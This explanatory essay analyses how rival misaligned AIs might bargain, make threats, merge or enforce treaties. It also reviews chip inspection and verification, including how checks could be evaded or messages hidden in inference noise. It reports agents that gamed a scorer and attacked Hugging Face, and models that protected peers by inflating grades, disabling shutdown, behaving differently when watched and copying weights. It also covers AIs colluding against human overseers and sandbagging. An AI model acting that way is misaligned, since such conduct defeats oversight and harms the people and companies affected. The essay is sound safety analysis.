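**Shifting power.** A deal that suits both sides today may not suit whichever side is stronger next year. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war against B now but only a 0.1 chance later, and each side loses 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to A. If A waits, it can expect to keep at most 0.2 of the later value, because B could get 0.8 by fighting. Suppose also that a tenth of the total value comes before the shift. Even if B hands over all of that tenth, peace is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2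 = 0.28 to A, so A attacks. B would promise not to exploit its future strength, but A has no reason to believe it.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. With AIs, the balance of power could shift much faster. Goldstein points to sudden jumps in ability and to AIs that improve themselves. He thinks sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, which leave room to keep adjusting the terms of a deal. If capability doubled every month, the balance could change during a negotiation, which is why Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in a hurry to make a deal.

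Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had a large military advantage. An AI's right to improve itself raises the same problem, because even a small concession makes the AI stronger in the next round of talks. Nearby planets might also give an AI more power, if the first to mine them could build more weapons.

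**First strikes.** Fearon compares two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if B does. Neither side is tempted to attack only if A's share is between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B. Such a share exists only if

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and attacking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.85, no deal can hold by itself. Both sides would still prefer a deal to a war, but each would have to rely on something besides the other's self-interest to keep the deal in place.

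A first-strike advantage is a serious worry if Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that AIs will find ways to attack faster than ways to defend. Fearon doubts that such advantages have often been large enough to cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to war, which leaves less room for other mistakes. He distinguishes it from weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring the attacker, which can make war less attractive to anyone who cares mainly about survival.

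**Some goods can't be divided.** Rivals may fight over something they can't split, such as a throne. Fearon doesn't find this a very convincing cause of war, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery may decide to fight after all, so Powell (2006) argues that indivisible goods are another case of parties being unable to commit to a deal. Space is very easy to divide. Control of a single AI that polices everyone would be harder to share, although the AIs could design it to serve all of them.

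**Missing focal points.** A *focal point* is an obvious place to stop, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Armies often respect these limits without a formal agreement because each side expects the other to. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

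Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would lack such limits because AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare in return. Two AIs would have more in common, since both would depend on chips, power plants and factories. Fearon also doubts that two parties who can talk would miss an outcome they both prefer merely because they couldn't coordinate. A lack of focal points therefore seems a smaller obstacle to bargaining between AIs than shifting power.

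None of this lets us predict whether a particular pair of AIs would fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular dispute turns violent is a matter of chance, like a coin toss.

### Threats and commitment races

A party can also try to get a better deal by giving up some of its own options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AIs could end up racing to make such commitments. He has in mind agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat.

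In the worked example, A could commit to fighting unless it gets 79%. B would still prefer 21% to its fallback of 20%, so it would give in. But B could instead commit to fighting unless it gets 39%.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 39% |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 70%, B gets 30% | A gets 61%, B gets 39% |
| **A commits to 79%** | A gets 79%, B gets 21% | War, worth 60% to A and 20% to B |

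Each side gains 9 points by committing if the other stays flexible and loses only 1 point if the other has also committed. If neither can see what the other is doing, each does better by committing if the other is less than 90% likely to commit. In one equilibrium, each side commits with 90% probability, so they go to war 81% of the time. These demands are extreme, and milder ones would clash less often. Still, two sides that agree completely about how strong each is can end up in a war that both wanted to avoid.

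AIs could end up fighting without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve to punish bullies, but one judges fairness by Nash's solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. In the third row of the earlier table, Nash's solution gives A 50.3% of space and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 50.6%. If A insisted on the larger share and B punished anything above the smaller one, they would fight over about 0.3% of space.

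Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might do this, because it would be under pressure to commit early, before it had time to think or learn about its rivals. It may not yet be very wise at that point. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. Threats are fairly rare among people today, but an AI could make itself carry one out by changing its own code, and its victim might have no way to retaliate. Kokotajlo holds these views weakly and isn't sure the problem is a big one.

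An AI might go further and change its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that this could help it bargain, threaten and resist blackmail, provided others could partly observe the change. If A stopped minding its losses from war, its share under Nash's solution would rise from 70% to 75%. But if B did the same, the bargaining range would disappear. Clifton adds that training could produce spiteful AIs by accident. If developers reward an AI for beating its opponents, it has a reason to harm them even when this also harms itself.

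Better commitment technology doesn't necessarily help. Clifton points out that it lets AIs carry out threats as well as keep promises, and more credible threats could encourage AIs to make more of them. One remedy is a conditional commitment, in which the parties agree in advance on a second procedure to use if their demands clash. Clifton also recommends work on a policy by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for parties with different standards of fairness. Under this policy, B would refuse A's unfair demands just often enough that A gains nothing on average by making them. For example, if B thinks 70% is fair and A demands 79%, B could accept about half the time, and the two would still avoid many wars.

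Nobody has shown that superintelligences would find a complete solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an AI could resist threats by not modelling its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

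Threats could make a multipolar world much worse for humans than dividing up space would. In a division, humans lose whatever their side gives up. But if an AI cares about people, its rivals can threaten to make them suffer, and might carry out the threat. Rivals would have no such reason to hurt anyone if the AI cared only about paperclips. Kokotajlo says that if an aligned AI got into many such fights, people would wish they had built the paperclip maker instead. Clifton describes a possible safeguard called a *surrogate goal*. Developers would make an AI respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would respond to threats against people. Blackmailers could then threaten the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if they went through with it.

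### Whether rival AIs would attack each other first

The opposing case is that rival AIs would attack or expose one another long before they could agree on anything. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils are obstacles to each other. Even a new version of an AI threatens the old one if its goals are slightly different. On this view, sabotage and failed takeovers would probably give humans plenty of warning.

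New AIs keep arriving, so each existing one has a limited time to act. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity this year, and that chance doubles every year. If it succeeds, it must then beat every other AI, and each AI is equally likely to win. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, its overall chance rises to about 2.4% after three years, so it should wait. If the number triples each year, its chance falls to about 0.3%, so it should attack immediately despite the low odds. An AI that improves slowly is therefore more likely to attack early. It might also betray a rival to the humans to win their trust and remove a competitor.

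Fearon's model implies that AIs with incompatible goals can still compromise. The paperclip maker would rather have half the universe for certain than a 50% chance of whatever remained after a war. An AI with a 1% chance of winning should also prefer to trade its claim for 2% of space, if anyone will accept. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 do roughly this when they use a 10% chance of a takeover to bargain for three quarters of space.

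The argument that AIs would betray each other is stronger. In one version, if two AIs both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning in the end. If only one attacks, its chance rises to 51% and the other's falls to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Without a penalty for attacking, each AI does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both waited. But attacking a rival that waits gains only one percentage point, so any reliable penalty larger than that would make waiting the best response to a rival that waits.

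*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful rivals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. This is some evidence that rival AIs wouldn't fight constantly, but animals can rarely destroy a rival species in one surprise attack, and they don't double in strength every few months.

At least early on, a misaligned AI seems more likely to be exposed by a rival than to face open war. While humans can still switch an AI off, a rival loses almost nothing by reporting it, and the accused AI has little to bargain with. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 gets a deal only after it has escaped and gained access to weapons. Misaligned AIs may also protect each other, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 do, if each expects to be powerless without an ally. A constant stream of new AIs would upset any division, because each could demand a share or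 threaten to fight for one. The existing AIs would therefore want a deal that also controls who may build new ones.

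## How a deal between AIs could be made binding

If rival AIs agreed to divide space, they would have to keep the agreement for years before anyone could settle much of that territory. The AI Futures Project describes each side's best plan as "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". If both sides follow this plan, a large enough shift in power will break the deal. The AIs therefore need a *commitment mechanism*, an arrangement that makes breaking the deal impossible or not worth doing.

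In the simplest arrangement, neither side can win without the other. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4's stolen copies and the Chinese model form something like a merged company inside DeepCent, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together throughout the research pipeline. Agent-4 contributes better algorithms, and the Chinese model gets Agent-4 past DeepCent's monitoring. Neither can take over alone, so both do better by continuing to cooperate.

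This kind of dependence can end. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 once its own model is nearly as capable. The two AIs stay allies because they are both still weaker than the United States. They have no such tie to Elara-3, which could soon become superintelligent and defeat them easily. The two allies might also build a decisive weapon first, though this is less likely. A deal between them and Elara-3 therefore needs something stronger to make it binding.

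### Inspecting and switching off chips

Inspectors can see whether a data centre is running, and they can cut its cables. The treaty in the 2026 scenario relies on these crude methods during the early shutdown. Inspectors from several countries watch the roughly 10% of AI computing power that stays on, and they cut the high-speed cables between its chips so that no one can train a new AI on them. Only 13% of computing power was serving outside users before the treaty, so the public keeps some access to AI, but the economy still suffers badly. The United States also carries out mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from adding to its biological weapons.

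Intelligence agencies in the story hope that undeclared chips make up less than 5% of the total. Even at that share, the hidden chips could have half as much computing power as all the chips the inspectors are monitoring, and their cables would be intact.

Today's uncertainty is about as large. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips, and investigators can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the remainder too, which leaves roughly a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. A site with the power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would be difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule one out.

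*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers where someone might hide a site of that size. Building on the seabed is technically possible but would require a conspicuous operation at sea. A site in a mine would be much easier to maintain. The easiest option is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would not seem unusual.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible treaty based on inspections and led by the United States and China. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Training an AI with more than 10^24 calculations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. The Chinese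 model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, about four times the limit.

Developers keep getting more capable models from the same number of calculations, so the proposal also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work technically if countries adopted it today, but they admit the political will doesn't exist. Rival AIs could use the same checks to police each other. The limits would probably work for less time than they would on humans, because a superintelligence should be much better than human researchers at finding new algorithms.

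### Checking what chips are doing

Switching off most of the world's chips is very expensive, so the parties would prefer to leave them on and check how they are used. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes an opponent that will exploit any gap in the checks but will comply if it is likely to get caught. How likely it has to be depends on what the opponent already gets from the deal. Suppose its share is s, and cheating wins it everything if nobody notices but leaves it with nothing if somebody does. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 1 − q on average, so a risk-neutral party will comply only if

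q > 1 − s

Deep-2, with half of space, would comply if the chance of detection were above 50%, but for Agent-4, with a quarter, the chance would have to be above 75%. A party with a smaller share has less to lose, so the checks on it need to be more likely to detect a violation.

One way to check compliance is to measure a chip's power use and network traffic from outside, and use software to tell whether the chip is training a new AI or running a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such software has worked in earlier research, but nobody in those studies was trying to evade detection. A government could disguise training as ordinary use by slowing it down. This might double the time or the number of chips needed, but a determined government could well accept that.

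The chips could also keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. An inspector could then repeat some of the work on another machine and compare the results. At present the results often differ slightly, for example because the two machines were handling different numbers of requests at once. A cheater can blame any mismatch on this noise or hide secret messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* aims to remove that excuse by reproducing the results exactly.

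*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to prove in milliseconds, rather than minutes, that a particular model produced an answer. The method doesn't cover training, so it can't rule out that someone has secretly trained a new model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything going into and out of a data centre, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The device is only a schematic design so far.

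A chip that blocked forbidden work would help even in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about, where none of these tools do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a second processor monitors the AI chip from inside a sealed case. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently blow its own fuses. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Under another proposal, a large training run could start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which would also give each AI a veto over new rivals.

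The AI Futures Project admits that the checks in its story work only because people had invested in them beforehand. In the real world, secure hardware is the most important missing tool. Most of the other tools work only on chips whose location the inspectors already know.

### A successor AI as the enforcer

Inspections would leave two suspicious AIs watching each other indefinitely, whereas Consensus-1 would replace them both. The AI Futures Project compares it to a government, which people accept because it stops their neighbours from stealing from them.

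In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design Consensus-1 to put enforcing the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. They then design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that show signs of any tampering. Chip factories switch to the new design, and both countries gradually replace their old chips while inspectors watch. The countries can start with the most important chips and move at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway.

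In the scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues consider, a side that broke the deal with 30% of the chips replaced would have to fight the 30% of its own chips that now ran Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's chips. For illustration, if power were proportional to chips and each side started with one unit, the defector would have 0.7 units against 1.3, compared with one against one before the replacement began.

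If one side starts with k times as many chips as the other and has replaced a fraction f of them, it can fight with k(1 − f) units against 1 + kf. It loses its advantage once

f > (k − 1) / 2k

In *AI 2027* the United States at one point has five times China's computing power, so k = 5 and the answer is 40%. The answer never exceeds 50%, however large k is. This helps explain why Kokotajlo and colleagues say the parties need to find only a supermajority of the chips on each side.

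The result depends on Consensus-1 being able to fight back. A government that planned to break the deal would probably first cut the power to its new chips. If it succeeded, it would face only its rival's one unit, and would keep its advantage until it had replaced (k − 1)/k of its chips.

| Stronger side's initial advantage | Share replaced before it loses its edge, if the new chips fight back | The same, if it can switch the new chips off first |
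|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal sides) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 times | 25% | 50% |
| 5 times | 40% | 80% |
| 10 times | 45% | 90% |

Consensus-1 would therefore need to control power supplies and weapons early, as well as chips. A and B would also need to replace their chips at a similar pace. If A had replaced 30% of its chips and B none, A would be outmatched if it broke the deal, but B could still break it with an even chance of winning.

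Hidden chips become less of a threat as the replacement goes on. Suppose two sides start with one unit of chips each, and one secretly keeps 5% of its old chips while everything else runs Consensus-1. The cheater would have 0.05 units against 1.95, so each hidden chip would have to be 39 times as effective as a normal one to match Consensus-1. Consensus-1 would also be searching for the hidden chips from inside the cheater's country.

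Better algorithms might still make up the difference. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which AIs speed up research a hundredfold and halve the cost of training a given model five to ten times within weeks or months, making training 32 to about 1,000 times cheaper. A hidden project would have far fewer chips for experiments, and cheaper training doesn't by itself provide military power. But if the treaty stopped everyone else's research, a hidden project might eventually catch up. In the 2026 scenario, the treaty ends with a speed limit on AI development instead of a permanent ban, which would make catching up harder.

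Chips are only a rough stand-in for power, because a side with fewer chips could have more nuclear weapons or factories. Consensus-1 would also need to keep its copies loyal to the treaty across distances that light takes years to cross.

The plan also requires the parties to give Consensus-1 the goals they intend. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences, because an AI that can reliably follow its developer's rules could follow a treaty instead. The AIs in the 2026 scenario are only "fairly certain" that they have succeeded. *AI 2027 Response* suggests that Agent-4 might be so worried about creating a misaligned successor that it would deliberately do the work badly. That worry should be even greater when a rival is helping to design the successor.

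A rival could also hide a loyalty to itself in the design, and a less capable AI might not find it. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 would have good reason to fear this because Agent-5 is far more capable. Human leaders who have seen only the decoy treaty are even less able to check the design.

### Merging two sets of goals

The idea of a jointly built successor is much older than *AI 2027*. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to make sure that its managers and staff act in its interest. AIs could merge without having to do this by building a third AI and giving it everything they own. It would maximise a weighted average of their *utility functions*, which are numerical measures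 of how much each AI values every outcome.

Dai thinks it would be much easier to check the new AI while it is being built than to prove what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. AIs could instead rewrite their own goals to match, but they might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Once only two groups were left, there might be no third party to do this.

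A weighted average doesn't necessarily give both sides a share of the space beyond Earth, though. In the earlier example, Elara-3 assigned 60 of its 100 points to Earth and 40 to the rest of space, while Deep-2 assigned 1 and 99. With equal weights, a merged AI would give Earth to Elara-3 and everything else to Deep-2, because that produces the highest total. Elara-3 would get 60 points, compared with 70 if it also had a quarter of the rest of space. Giving Elara-3's goals more weight would change nothing until the weight passed about 71%, and then Elara-3 would get everything. To guarantee it a quarter of the rest of space, the parties would have to write that share into the merged AI's instructions.

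Dai described a similar problem in a later post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In his example, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither places any value on a smaller share. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss to choose the goal, but an AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options.

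Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. Suppose two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but the combinations differ. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt costs 2. On its own, each AI would try, because it expects an attempt to yield 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the cost. If they merged and averaged their beliefs, the new AI would give each combination a 45% chance. An attempt would then yield an expected 1.35, which is less than the cost, so the new AI would leave the safe shut. Since both AIs expect to do better alone, neither agrees to merge.

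Dai still thinks AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans can. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argues that this could mean safety measures put an AI at a disadvantage. If humans can shut an AI down or change its goals, that AI seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't allow this. These controls would make it safer but less able to make deals, and rivals that could merge might outcompete it.

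*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, in which case merging them is no more realistic than merging two people's. This is a serious problem for a literal weighted average, but less of one for a successor like Consensus-1 that follows a negotiated treaty, because its designers don't need to extract a formula from either parent. The designers still need to know what they want and how to build an AI that will do it.

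### Programs that read each other's code

Two AIs might not need a successor if each could see how the other made its decisions. Suppose they each have to decide once, at the same time, whether to keep a treaty. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B keeps the treaty | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the treaty** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks it** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by breaking the treaty, and the same is true for B. So they both break it and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by keeping it.

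In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could change if the players chose computer programs to decide for them and each program could read the other's code. One of his programs keeps the treaty only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program CliqueBot. If both players choose CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If one switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot breaks the treaty and the switcher gets at most 1. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore a *program equilibrium*, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a set of programs where no player can do better by changing only its own.

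Cooperation that depends on the programs being exact copies is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one extra comment in the code would end the cooperation, even though it has no effect on what the program does.

Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a sturdier method based on mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, because each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate:

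1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this just by examining FairBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. The system therefore proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

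An opponent can't exploit FairBot as long as the proof system never proves anything false. FairBot may search forever for a proof, but later researchers showed that a version with a limit on the length of proofs also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

When programs can read each other's code, cooperation is possible but not certain. Two programs that always break the treaty are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread over time. They see this partly as a danger, because AIs meant to monitor each other might collude against humans instead.

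Even simple programs have been hard for other programs to analyse in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code before playing. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

Superintelligences would be better at reading each other's code, but they would also have much more of it to read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. A neural network's weights are easy to copy but very hard to understand, and nobody can yet prove from them that an AI will keep a promise. An AI could also show its rival one program and run another, so the parties would still need inspectors or secure chips.

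Checking that two networks are identical is much easier, because the parties can compare the weights number by number without understanding them. CliqueBot uses this test, and Consensus-1 would pass it if both countries ran exact copies. Passing would show that neither side had altered its copy. Before handing over their chips, though, the parties would still have to understand that one network well enough to know what it would do once they were gone.

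## What present AI agents show about cooperation among AIs

Present AI agents are much weaker than the AIs in the scenarios, but some already cooperate, occasionally against the wishes of the people who run them. Cooperation among AIs can take three forms that are easy to confuse: copies of one model working together, different models colluding on a task, and AIs with conflicting long-term goals striking a deal. The treaty between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 is of the third kind, so we can learn little about it from evidence that copies help each other.

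Copies of one model have already worked together on a large scale, in an incident in July 2026. The evidence that different models collude is weaker. No AIs with conflicting long-term goals made a deal in the studies discussed here.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same thing but get in each other's way, come into conflict when they want different things, and collude when they cooperate in ways that people don't want. From a human point of view, the treaties in the scenarios are collusion, and the AIs have to avoid the other two failures to reach them. Two of the paper's seven risk factors, information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, are close to Fearon's two main causes of war.

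### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

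Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. On the evening of July 8, an agent with one of these tasks posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that used this shortcut. So they started looking for a way to fool the scorer, which would have helped all of them.

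The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer began giving out work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to the newcomer. The agents also set up personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing each other's plans, and eventually cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 agents posted keys for signing, and they sent 429 signed messages.

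By working together, the agents did things that no single agent could have done. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Some agents left behind a small program to post a message to the board once the scorer started, and one of these messages revealed the beginning of the scorer's command. The agent that left the program gained nothing and risked failing its own task if the program malfunctioned.

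The attack grew out of this research, as the agents looked for records at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. On July 11 they found a way into the company's servers, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. By early the next morning they had reached private database records and code. Many of the agents then stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

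METR had an AI label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, empowering the group or returning favours. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, but they suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own task.

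Several agents gave up their own chances for the group, often under pressure from others, by agreeing to experiments that would probably make them fail. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but eventually reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Like many of the volunteers, it believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the calculated flag, so it was giving up less than it might seem.

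Explicit trades were very rare. In one of the few that METR found, two agents each agreed to keep watch over the same file in case the other crashed. This makes sense, because agents that want the same thing have little to bargain about. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. So some of the cooperation was between different models, but both came from one developer and had the same kind of task. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which would make their behaviour less surprising. METR did not investigate this.

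The agents usually knew that nobody had authorised the attack, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. However, one refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it.

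METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. Rival AIs might be more willing to report each other, since these agents had no competitor to remove and no obvious reward for reporting.

### How the agents' coordination failed

The agents' biggest mistake, which hundreds of them shared, was trying to fool a scorer that, as far as METR understands, did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first evening. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer and attacked a company in the process. Adding more copies of the same model did little to correct the error, perhaps because they had all read the same paper about ExploitGym and drawn the same conclusion.

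The agents also interfered with each other's work. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed its shared files after it had told everyone to leave them alone. A third accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an unintended response. The agents began signing their messages shortly afterward.

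The agents were also overconfident. Their computing environments occasionally restarted, and several agents claimed to have found a pattern in the restarts. They told others to prepare for the next one, which didn't come when they expected. At another agent's urging, one agent tried to cause a restart and apparently destroyed its own run.

By July 13 the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. METR finds it hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. The superintelligences in the scenarios would presumably be better at coordinating, but coordinating would also be harder for them, since they start with different goals and have reasons to deceive each other.

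METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. This weakens their account, because the model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. They worry that it made the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but can't rule it out. The number of messages is much more certain than any claim about why the agents sent them.

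### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of cooperation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave a model a routine job, such as grading another AI agent's work or tidying the server that held that agent's weights. If the model did the job honestly, the other agent would be shut down or deleted. The model also learned how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

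Researchers led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song tested eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight sometimes protected another AI agent. They inflated its grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism, graded honestly only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. They did this even for bad peers but more often for good ones, and the highest rate was 99%. Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompts did not mention protecting peers.

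*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with five of the models. The pattern mostly recurred, but the effect sizes were less reliable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team didn't get their original Gemini numbers either when they reran the model with the same setup. The replication used 50 runs per condition according to the paper's text (a table gives 100), which was enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

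To test whether models were loyal to AIs in particular, the replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, keeping the history of the relationship the same. Across the four models tested, protection rates for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. The original researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), had suggested that either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" could explain the behaviour. The human version of the test favours the first explanation. A model that is equally reluctant to harm humans and AIs gives us little reason to expect AIs to side with each other against humans, although it may still disobey its instructions.

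Another possible explanation is that models misunderstand what their users want. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted its own shutdown. The model was trying to finish what it thought was its main task, and it stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Misunderstanding seems less likely to explain why models protect their peers, at least for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where it misbehaved, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead.

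It is hard to guess from these results what more capable AIs would do. Among five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, the larger ones generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. Longer reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The model had only read about the other agent and got nothing from it in return, so none of this was bargaining. DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal because the deal serves its goals, and it would presumably let Safer-4 be shut down if that served them better.

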